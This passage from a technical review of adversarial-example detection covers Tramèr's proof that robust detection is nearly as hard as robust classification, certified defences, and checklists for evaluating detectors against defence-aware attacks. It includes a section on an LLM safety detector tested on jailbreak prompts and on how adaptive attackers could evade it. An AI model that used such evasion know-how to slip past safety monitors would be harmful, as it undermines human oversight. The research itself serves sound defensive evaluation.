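Zhang and colleagues object that even if an encoder met the condition, no choice of $\varepsilon$ would be right. They show one altered picture that looks much like the original although some pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by more than 0.3. Another looks different although no value changed by that much. For example, brightening a whole photograph by 0.35 may leave it easy to recognise, while a faint word written across it at a contrast of 0.25 can change its meaning. A bound below 0.3 therefore leaves out some changes that people would overlook, and a bound above 0.3 forces the encoder to treat some pictures with different meanings as alike.

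The objection refutes the claim that one bound could make embeddings follow human judgement, but it is weaker against a guarantee that covers only small changes. The illusions in the table used changes of at most 16/255, or 0.063. A guarantee up to that size would stop all of them, and the counterexample arises only at sizes well above it. Attackers could still use larger changes, rotations or visible stickers, and a defender would need other protection against those.

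### Training and certifying encoders

Adversarial training can reduce the movement without any guarantee. One objective that needs no labels penalises the movement directly:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\bigl\|E_\theta(x')-E_0(x)\bigr\|_2^2\Bigr]$$

Here $E_\theta$ is the encoder being trained and $E_0$ is a fixed copy of the original. Keeping $E_\theta$ close to $E_0$ preserves the distances between meanings. This matters because an encoder that sent every picture to the same point would have $\gamma=0$ and be useless.

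Two well-known methods for training robust vision-language encoders are TeCoA and FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe TeCoA as contrastive adversarial training and FARE as unsupervised adversarial training. They add that existing defences often reduce accuracy to gain robustness. Zhang and colleagues had expected a significant loss for shared embeddings, partly because some modalities never appear together in the training data. A test of this approach would have to report accuracy on clean inputs and the largest movement a strong attack can cause. Any movement found by searching is only a lower limit on $\gamma$, so a weak search would make the encoder look safer than it is.

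A certificate avoids that problem because it proves an upper limit for every permitted change. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, certify the predictions of models that take several modalities at once, such as a camera image together with a depth image. Their method repeatedly draws a small random sample of elements, such as pixels or audio frames, from each modality, classifies each sample and returns the most common answer. Let $q$ be the chance that a sample contains none of the elements the attacker changed. Apart from small rounding terms, the answer can't change if

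$$p_A-p_B\;\ge\;2(1-q)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower limit on the share of samples that give the winning answer and $p_B$ an upper limit on the share for the runner-up. Suppose the method samples 100 of 10,000 pixels and 10 of 1,000 audio frames, and the attacker changes ten pixels and five frames. Then $q$ is about 0.86, and the winner needs a lead of 28 percentage points.

This guarantee assumes the attacker changes a limited number of elements, by any amount, whereas an illusion may change nearly every pixel slightly. If every pixel changes, $q$ is zero and no lead is large enough for the guarantee to hold. The certificate also protects the prediction for only one task and does not limit how far an embedding can move. Zhang and colleagues note that certification by interval bounds, which tracks the possible range of values through a network, may be feasible for shared encoders once the task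 is known. A defender would then need a separate certificate for each task, but a shared embedding is attractive because it also serves tasks nobody had in mind when training it.

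## Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

An encoder that met the separation condition of the last section would make a detector redundant, because a program could already classify altered images correctly. Conversely, Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust to every change up to a distance $\varepsilon$ can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust to every change up to $\varepsilon/2$. If computing time is unlimited, robust detection is therefore not much easier than robust classification.

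Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. If at most one bit has flipped, the receiver can also correct the message. For example, 010 must have been 000, the only valid message within one flip. Tramèr's classifier corrects altered images in much the same way.

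### From rejecting to classifying

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier $f$ that may answer "reject" instead of giving a label. It succeeds on a clean input $x$ with label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, answers either $y$ or "reject". Its robust error is the share of clean inputs on which it fails:

$$\beta=\Pr_{(x,y)}\bigl[\,f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(x')\notin\{y,\text{reject}\}\ \text{for some }x'\text{ with }d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\,\bigr]$$

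Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. The theorem turns the detector into a classifier whose robust error at distance $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$ and whose error on clean inputs is no higher than the detector's.

The new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input. If it finds none, it picks a label at random.

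For $\varepsilon=8/255$, we can picture a photograph of a dog as the centre of a circle with a radius of 8 colour levels. If the detector succeeds on this photograph, it outputs "dog" or "reject" everywhere inside the circle. Suppose an attacker moves the photograph 4 levels from the centre. If the detector accepts the altered version, it labels it "dog". If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within 4 levels of the altered version for a picture that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original photograph is within that range. Every picture in the range is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so any that the detector accepts has the label "dog". The classifier can therefore fail only on photographs where the detector fails.

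A single colour value shows why the distance has to halve. If the original value is 100, the detector's guarantee covers 92 to 108. An attacker who moves the value to 104 makes the classifier search from 100 to 108, which is within the guarantee. If the attacker could reach 106, the classifier would search from 102 to 110. That range excludes the original and extends beyond the guarantee, so the search might find a picture at 110 that the detector accepts as a wolf.

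The construction can produce a more robust classifier than the one behind the detector. In the two-pixel model from the first section, the picture $(0.5,\,0.5)$ is a "cat", and an attacker can change the answer once the bound exceeds 0.033. A detector with a threshold of 0.01 stops every attack on this picture up to 0.09, so the theorem guarantees a classifier that withstands attacks up to 0.045. At that bound the strongest attack is $(0.545,\,0.545)$, where $f$ is +0.035 and the model alone would answer "dog". The detector rejects this picture, and every picture it accepts within 0.045 of it has $f$ at −0.08 or below, so the search returns "cat".

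Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier that withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be used to build a detector for changes of up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose it accepts an altered image of a dog at distance $\varepsilon$ from the original. The point halfway between the two images must then have the same label as the altered one. That point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original, where the classifier labels everything "dog", so the accepted label is correct. The paper states this for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which exists for changes of colour if one ignores rounding. The detector also rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under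 changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$.

Both proofs rely on the triangle inequality, so they don't cover stickers measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they hide, because that measure doesn't satisfy the inequality.

### What the search would cost

The search is trivial with two pixels, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Most of them can take nine whole-number levels within 4 of their current level, which gives up to $9^{3072}$, or about $10^{2931}$, pictures to check. A search that follows gradients would be faster but could miss the pictures that the detector accepts. The theorem therefore allows for a fast, robust detector even if no equally fast and robust classifier exists.

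Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because nobody knew how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers more robust. A shortage of data seems to be the greater obstacle. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but falls short only on new ones. The construction needs no data beyond what the detector used, so a robust detector would imply a classifier that is unusually robust for the amount of data used.

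Later work gives some support to this view. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra computation on each input. Despite the extra computation, none of them improved on ordinary robust classifiers once the attacks took the defences into account. But Gluch and colleagues also prove that computation after the input arrives can make a defence strictly stronger than any fixed model. They prove this for an artificial task built from cryptography, in which every correct answer requires a long calculation, so the result doesn't establish that the same is true for photographs.

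Another way around the theorem is to rely on limits to the attacker's computing power. The definition of robust error counts every bad input within $\varepsilon$, including those that no attacker could find in practice. Gluch and colleagues mention 2020 work by Garg and colleagues that uses digital signatures to build classifiers that an attacker with realistic resources can't fool, although one with unlimited computing power always can. A detector built this way would have a high robust error by Tramèr's definition, so the theorem would imply nothing useful about it. Its security would rest on the difficulty of forging signatures. The detectors in the earlier sections had no comparable protection.

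### Checking published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to judge whether published results were plausible. If the inventors of a detector claim far more at distance $\varepsilon$ than the best known classifier achieves at $\varepsilon/2$, they have either made an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector. Many papers report only separate error rates, for which a cautious estimate is

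$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{share of attacks missed}-\text{error on clean inputs}$$

For example, a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues presented in 2021 had a false positive rate of 20%. It missed at most 19% of defence-aware attacks that changed an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 4, and the classifier's clean error was 5%. These figures imply that a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 2 should exist, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. Their MNIST test allowed changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker can often replace one digit with another.

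For 12 of 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier better than any then known. Four of the 14 are familiar from earlier sections. Changes without a fraction are Euclidean distances:

| Detector | Images | Change allowed | Robust accuracy implied by the claims | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
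| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of the inventors had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they held for all attacks. The noise test of Roth and colleagues passed the check because they had reported a weaker result against a defence-aware attack, yet a better attack had already reduced the test's detection rate to zero. The check can therefore expose an implausibly strong claim, but a detector that passes may still be useless. The check also doesn't work when inventors report only an AUC, because an AUC doesn't give the error rates at any particular threshold.

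Certified defences come with proofs, so their results don't depend on the strength of an attack. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached a similar 37% at 8/255. The classifier's accuracy at 8/255 was 33%, and the detector's was 32% at 16/255. The option to reject roughly doubled the distance that the guarantee covered, as the theorem and its converse would suggest.

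### How the comparison looks now

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under strong attacks. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% under attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues built it using adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images, as described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The second-ranked classifier scored 75.28% against the standard attacks, but 73.10% after someone adapted an attack to it.

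Under the theorem, detectors at 16/255 should be compared with the figure of 73.71% at 8/255. The converse would turn the leading classifier into a detector that matches that figure but would reject about 20 of every 100 clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

Most of the detectors in the earlier sections used a bound of 8/255, so they should be compared with classifiers at 4/255. Tramèr gives a robust accuracy of 79% for the best CIFAR-10 classifier of 2021 trained without external data. Today's figure is probably higher, because the best robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen by about seven percentage points since then. For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies between 26% and 64%. A claim of more than 64% for an ImageNet detector at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier with record robust accuracy at 4/255, though possibly a very slow one.

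A detector adds little when a classifier without one is already more robust. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier without a detector has more than twice the robust accuracy that *A Few Large Shifts* reports at the same bound for a detector that rejects 5% of clean images.

The comparison covers only fast classifiers. RobustBench's documentation, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, limits the benchmark to models without an optimisation loop, which would exclude the classifier from Tramèr's construction. A slow classifier could in principle outperform every model on the leaderboard.

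A perfect score may also be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the robust accuracy of current methods would level off near 90% at 8/255, however much data and computing power they used. In a small study, people gave the original label for only about 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer fitted. A detector with robust accuracy above 90% at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that does better than people on this test, which is a reason to look for a fault in the attack.

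### Replacing labels with distances

Tramèr states the theorem only for classes, but an encoder returns a vector instead of one of ten labels. The proof can be adapted to encoders, but the following analysis of it is not a published result.

Suppose a detector for an encoder $E$ accepts a clean input $x$. For every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either rejects $x'$ or the embedding has barely moved:

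$$\|E(x')-E(x)\|_2\le\tau$$

We can now build a new encoder that returns the embedding of any input the detector accepts. If the detector rejects an input, the encoder searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an accepted input and returns that input's embedding. By the same two-circle argument, if the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the search always finds an accepted input, and any it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The new encoder's output is therefore at most $\tau$ from the clean embedding.

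The search and the triangle inequality for pixels don't involve labels. The proof uses labels only to define a wrong answer, and the tolerance $\tau$ can define it instead. In the notation of the last section, the new encoder has $\gamma\le\tau$ at half the bound for every clean input on which the detector succeeds.

Replacing labels with embedding distances weakens the converse more. Its proof compares the altered input with the halfway point, and the halfway point with the original. If the labels match in both comparisons, all three are equal, but if the embeddings are at most $\tau$ apart in both, the altered and original embeddings may be $2\tau$ apart. An encoder that keeps movement below 0.2 would therefore give a detector that guarantees only that movement stays below 0.4.

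We also have to choose $\tau$, except in zero-shot classification with a fixed list of labels, where the encoder and the list together are a classifier and the original theorem applies. An encoder that serves unknown tasks needs a $\tau$ small enough for the finest distinction that any of those tasks requires. On ImageBind, the correct label's average lead over a random wrong one would require a $\tau$ below about 0.2. A detector that guaranteed this at 8/255 would imply an encoder whose embeddings move by less than 0.2 at 4/255, while ImageBind's own move by at least 0.93. Such an encoder would be a breakthrough comparable to those that the published detectors implied for classifiers. A detector that allowed movements of 0.9 would imply much less, but it would also let many illusions through.

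The adaptation works because each clean input has one correct embedding to compare with. A program that writes text may have many correct answers to the same input, so a difference between two answers doesn't show that either is wrong. The defence in Gluch and colleagues' classification theorem treats disagreement between two models as a sign of error, which is justified only if each input has a single correct label. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes producing and checking an answer as equivalent tasks in classification, where few outputs are possible, but states that no clear reduction between them is known for generated outputs. It reports that *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with Struss, identified generative tasks for which detecting adversarial inputs is strictly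 harder than correcting the answers.

### When almost every input is near a boundary

The theorem also carries some limits on classifiers over to detectors. If the available data can't produce a classifier that withstands changes of size $r$, it can't produce a detector that withstands $2r$. (When Tramèr applies this to an earlier result, the paper prints $r/2$, but the theorem gives $2r$.)

One source of such limits is concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, any region that holds a modest share of the inputs is close to nearly all the others. Gilmer and colleagues in 2018 and Mahloujifar and colleagues in 2019 used this to explain why adversarial examples might be unavoidable. For inputs whose values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, if a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of them wrong, the share within Euclidean distance $r$ of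 a mistake is at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of a mistake and 99% are within 4.65. In 3,072 dimensions a typical input is about 55 from the centre, so 4.65 is a change of only 8%.

A detector can help by rejecting doubtful inputs, but only a little. Suppose a flat boundary through the centre separates dogs from cats. A classifier that uses this boundary protects 90% of inputs against changes of up to 0.13. A detector that rejects the 10% of inputs nearest the boundary leaves a strip 0.25 wide between the accepted dogs and the accepted cats, so it protects the other 90% against changes of up to 0.25. No detector can do noticeably better. This is the factor of two from the theorem, and 0.25 is still tiny next to 55.

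This assumes that clean inputs form a single cluster and that the boundary cuts through a dense part of it. If dogs and cats form separate clusters with a wide gap between them, the formula sets no useful limit, because a classifier may make no mistakes on clean inputs. The distribution must also be concentrated under the same distance measure that limits the attacker. For an attack on pixels, this applies to the distribution of photographs, not of their embeddings. People can usually recognise a slightly altered photograph, which researchers generally take as evidence that robust classification is possible, so concentration probably isn't the main obstacle when the allowed perturbations are small.

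### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) give a more hopeful result. As Gluch and colleagues summarise it, the learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering and may abstain on some of them. It makes few mistakes on the inputs it labels and rarely abstains on natural ones. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, and the test inputs don't have to be close to clean ones.

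Abstaining can protect against arbitrary inputs when each input is a single number. Suppose every input above some unknown threshold is a dog and every input below it is a cat. The highest cat in the training data is at 0.40 and the lowest dog is at 0.42, so any threshold in between fits the data. A learner that abstains between 0.40 and 0.42 and labels everything else never makes a mistake, whatever the attacker sends. With 1,000 training examples, it would abstain on only about 0.2% of clean inputs on average.

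This simple rule fails when the classifier can draw more complicated boundaries. For almost any new input, some boundary that fits the training data will give it a different label, so the learner would abstain on nearly every input. Seeing the test batch helps because the learner can search for a single boundary that fits all the training data but changes the labels of many test inputs at once. If the batch is clean and the boundaries are simple enough for the amount of data, such a boundary is unlikely to exist. If one does exist, the learner abstains on the inputs whose labels it changes.

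The guarantee requires a family of classifiers with a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for thresholds like the one above, but for neural networks it tends to grow with the number of weights. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, and a guarantee of this kind is then weak.

The result doesn't conflict with Tramèr's theorem, because it limits the share of mistakes in a batch and doesn't require the learner to handle every possible change to each clean input. This makes it a poor fit for the attacks on shared embeddings, since a learner allowed a 1% error rate can mislabel one input in a batch of 100, and that input could be the illusion. Like the two-sample tests, the learner also has to wait for a batch, and it needs a fixed labelling task, which a shared encoder doesn't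 have.

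## What a new detector would have to show

Most of the detectors that later failed had looked convincing because their inventors tested them with attacks that were too weak or had the wrong aim. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the mistakes they had seen into a checklist for people who build or review defences. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all.

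### The attacker and the deployed score

The inventors of a detector first have to say which attackers it should stop. Carlini and colleagues ask them to specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and which changes the attacker may make to an input. Without these details, nobody can refute the claim that the detector works, because its inventors can dismiss any successful attack as one they never meant to stop. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may show that the detector has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim.

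The goal needs to be defined especially carefully for shared embeddings, because a detector might stop attacks on an image generator, which need close alignment with the target, but miss attacks on a classifier, which don't.

Carlini and colleagues assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the system's answers. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A secret reference set of clean photographs is easy to replace, but keeping it secret may help little, since attackers can collect similar photographs. In GeoDetect's tests, the attacker used different clean images from the detector's, and the neighbour score still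 fell close to chance on some models.

The attack then has to target the complete system as it would be deployed, including every score the detector combines. A standard attack with its usual settings isn't enough, because its designers tuned it on earlier defences. Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons the defence might fail. They then wrote a loss that gradient descent could minimise, chose a search method, and revised both after each attempt.

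### Counting success and evasion together

An altered input is useful to an attacker only if it both fools the model and passes the detector. How often both happen can't be calculated from the separate rates of fooling the model and passing the detector, which is why the estimate for JPEG-resistant illusions on ImageBind ranged from 28% to 56%.

Averages over several attacks can also hide successes. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 6 of ten, and another on images 5 to 9. Their success rates are 60% and 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 90% of the images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting by input. If $s_a(x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ on input $x$ fools the model, passes the detector and stays within the bound, and 0 otherwise, the share to report is

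$$\frac1n\sum_{x}\max_a\, s_a(x)$$

### False alarms when attacks are rare

This share depends on the detector's threshold, and the threshold has to suit the traffic that the detector will see. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, and the detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

With one attack in 10,000 inputs, 95% detection and 5% false positives, the detector raises about 500 false alarms for every 0.95 real ones. Only 0.19% of alarms are real, or about one in 530. The table shows what happens if the detector could keep its 95% detection rate at stricter thresholds:

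| False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

Real detectors catch fewer attacks as the threshold gets stricter, so Carlini and colleagues ask for the whole curve of detection against false positives.

Measuring such low rates takes a lot of clean data. A detector that raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean images could still have a false positive rate of about 0.15%. To support a claim of a 0.01% rate, it would have to raise none on about 30,000. The clean images should also include noisy and unusual ones like those real users send.

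A detector that catches 95% of adversarial inputs may not be enough against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of passing, the attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts.

### Making the attack stronger until the result settles

A detection rate measured against a short attack can fall when the attack runs for more steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. With a perturbation bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient-based attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although some defences have required a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so saving computation is a poor reason to stop early. Carlini and colleagues also recommend varying the step size and trying several random starting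 points.

Evaluators should also test the attack at a range of perturbation bounds. Its success rate should never fall as the bound grows, and should eventually reach the rate at which the detector accepts genuine inputs. A large enough bound lets the attacker turn a photograph of a dog into a genuine photograph of a wolf, and a detector that accepts 95% of clean images will accept about 95% of the results. If the attack still fails at that bound, the attack is flawed.

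Comparing attacks can also expose a failed one, as when GeoDetect's informed attacker did worse than its uninformed one on ALBEF and TCL. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a similar warning sign in the evaluation of Sabre, a defence that kept higher accuracy against a 100-step attack than against a single-step one. Sabre's inventors had tried neither an adaptive attack nor a gradient-free one, and they had reported 30% accuracy for adversarial training, a rival defence, at a perturbation bound where it normally keeps over 90%. The paper reports that fixing one line of code was enough to break Sabre.

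### Planting an adversarial example for the attack to find

These comparisons can reveal a weak attack only if it leaves a visible inconsistency. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests the attack directly by giving it a problem known to have a solution.

One way to test whether an attack is strong enough is to give it a problem with a known solution. The evaluator keeps all of the network except the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. Around one clean image, the evaluator samples some altered images well inside the perturbation bound and at least one on its edge, then trains a new last layer to answer 0 for the clean image and the inner samples, and 1 for those on the edge. If the new layer classifies all of them correctly, at least one adversarial example exists within the bound. An attack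 that can't find any is too weak to support a claim about the original network. If a random search with about as many tries also finds one, the problem was too easy to test the attack.

For a detector, the test is run twice. The regular version plants only images that the detector accepts, so the attack has to change the answer without being rejected. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely rejects anything in this artificial problem. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to change the answer with an image that the detector *rejects*. A suitable attack should pass both versions.

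Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, requiring each attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. Eleven evaluations failed. In one, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time because some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack always found one. The corrected attack reduced the defence's accuracy from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

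Another failure involved a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. An attack that copied the features of a clean image scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since two poor evaluations passed it. In one, the attack worked, but the inventors had set it to move away from the classifier's answer instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

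The test should be easy to apply to shared encoders, because zero-shot classification already computes each label's score as a dot product with the embedding. A tester could add a two-class layer on top of ImageBind's image embeddings and leave the detector unchanged.

### A detector that trains against attacks on itself

Hosseini and colleagues had little success with training a detector against fresh attacks, since theirs ended up catching 2.9% of adversarial images. A newer attempt by the inventors of GraphRectify does better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. If the classifier gives an input $x$ the label $\hat y$, the anomaly score is

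$$a(x)=1-p_v(\hat y\mid x)$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier gives to that label. Each label has its own threshold, chosen to reject about 5% of clean images.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained using an activation signature for each class. To build a signature, Vashagh and Razavi-Far choose up to 256 of the classifier's neurons whose outputs best separate genuine images of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. They record each neuron's median output and typical spread on genuine images of the class. An image is close to the signature if these neurons' outputs for it are near the medians, measured in units of the spread.

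For a training image with true label $y$ and a chosen wrong label $r$, a seven-step search within 8/255 then looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f(x'),r\bigr)-\ell\bigl(g(x'),y\bigr)+0.05\,G(x',r)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the verifier and $\ell$ the usual classification loss. $G$ is large when the image is far from the signature of $r$ or closer to another class's signature. The search therefore produces images that the classifier labels $r$, that the verifier no longer labels $y$, and that resemble a genuine $r$ inside the classifier. The verifier learns to give these images their original label. The finished detector doesn't use the signatures.

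The tests used CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The main attack took 80 steps within 8/255 and optimised against the classifier and the verifier together. Another attack limited the Euclidean size of the change to 3.0. "Bypass" is the share of successful adversarial images that the detector accepted at its own thresholds. These are averages over three training runs:

| Images | Limit on the change | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | Bypass |
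|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN | 8/255 per value | 0.808 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| STL-10 | 8/255 per value | 0.799 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 3.0 | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | Euclidean 3.0 | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | Euclidean 3.0 | 0.879 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training against attacks on the verifier. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the full detector had a bypass rate of 53.8% and an AUC of 0.817. Without this training, the bypass rate was 99.8% and the AUC was 0.010, so the detector nearly always scored altered images as cleaner than genuine ones. This makes sense because, without the training, the verifier stays close to a copy of the classifier and makes the same mistakes.

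The signatures didn't help detection. Leaving them out raised the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.791 to 0.832 and lowered the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%. They did help the verifier classify clean images more accurately.

This evaluation meets several of the requirements. Vashagh and Razavi-Far state the bound, attack the score they deploy and measure evasion only on images that fool the classifier. They also attack four simpler scores, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, and about 97% or more of the adversarial images get past each of them. This shows that the attack can work, but not that it is as strong as possible against the verifier. The claim is also modest enough to pass the comparison with the best classifiers at half the bound.

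The detection rates are low for a service, though. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 38.8% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate would be right in about one of every 1,300 alarms.

It is also unclear whether the bypass rate would stay near 57% under a stronger attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report results for more than 80 steps or for bounds other than 8/255. They tried three attacks within that bound, and the results on CIFAR-10 differed by less than half a percentage point. But all three attacks are variants of projected gradient descent or finish with it, so their agreement adds little evidence. An attack that doesn't use gradients against the verifier would be a better test. Each attack also aimed at a label fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine wrong labels and keep the best result.

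The Euclidean results look worse than they are on two of the image sets. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture by 8/255 gives a Euclidean change of

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$$

A limit of 3.0 therefore allows larger changes than those used to train the verifier. STL-10 pictures normally have 27,648 values, and the same calculation gives 5.2 for them, so a limit of 3.0 is stricter for that dataset. This probably explains why the bypass rate is much lower on STL-10. The attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255 per value, but a defender can't expect real attackers to stay within 8/255.

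### Claims about attackers who do not adapt

Some detectors come with no evidence about attackers who know how they work. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, look for unsafe behaviour in language models using only examples of safe behaviour. They convert the model's internal activations at the end of its response into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They then group about 206,000 safe examples into clusters. In the simpler of their two versions, a response's anomaly score is its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, measured on at most a few hundred features.

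Across six language models, the two versions caught between 26% and 72% of unsafe examples at a 5% false positive rate. The examples included harmful requests, hateful language and prompts from eight methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Those methods target the language model, not the detector, so the figures apply to attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who knows the detector might do much better. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe examples mostly activated the same features at different strengths, so the attacker might only have to adjust those strengths.

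Carlini and colleagues think tests against attackers who do not know about the detector are of very limited use, and they see no justification for a defence that stops only such attackers. Carlini and Wagner included these attackers in their 2017 paper to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they now discourage others from citing the paper to support such tests.

This is right for a defence that people will rely on against determined attackers. But a limited claim can be useful when something other than the detector prevents attackers from adapting. For example, someone who searches old logs or an existing training set with a new detector is looking at inputs made before the detector existed. A service might also want to catch people who reuse published illusions. Comparing an image with altered copies of itself would do that well on ImageBind, where it catches an estimated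 99.8% of ordinary illusions at 5% false positives. The claim becomes less reliable once the detector is in regular use and attackers can see which inputs get through.

Even a limited claim needs a realistic false positive rate. Chen and colleagues tested the simpler version on two collections of harmless text unlike its safe examples. With the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar safe examples, it rejected between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the language model. After they adjusted the scores using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, it rejected at most 4.1%. They don't recommend using detectors of this kind alone in place of those trained on unsafe examples.

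### Single inputs for statistics, a proven bound for geometry

A detector based on high-dimensional statistics also needs a detection rate for single inputs, because good results on batches of 50 don't show that it can find one illusion among thousands of ordinary photographs. If it rejects only inputs that look more anomalous than every held-out clean input, limiting false positives to 0.01% takes 9,999 clean inputs. The evaluation should report the share of defence-aware illusions that exceed this threshold, and test enough illusions to measure that share well. If the detector caught 95 out of 100, its true detection rate could be from about 89% to 98%. The limit on false positives also may not hold if users start sending different kinds of photographs, as the results on unfamiliar text suggest.

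The main evidence for an enforced geometry would be a proven upper limit on how far an attacker can move an embedding. The inventors could compute this limit for each test image, then report the share of images that the encoder labels correctly and for which the limit is too small to let a wrong label overtake the correct one. Such a proof covers only the images they checked, as Carlini and colleagues note, so the share is an estimate for new images.

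They would also have to report how much accuracy the encoder loses on clean inputs. For a version of ImageBind, that means repeating the original tests on both photographs and sounds. The sound test is especially important because ImageBind never trained on sounds paired with text, so changing the image encoder's geometry could weaken the link between sounds and text.
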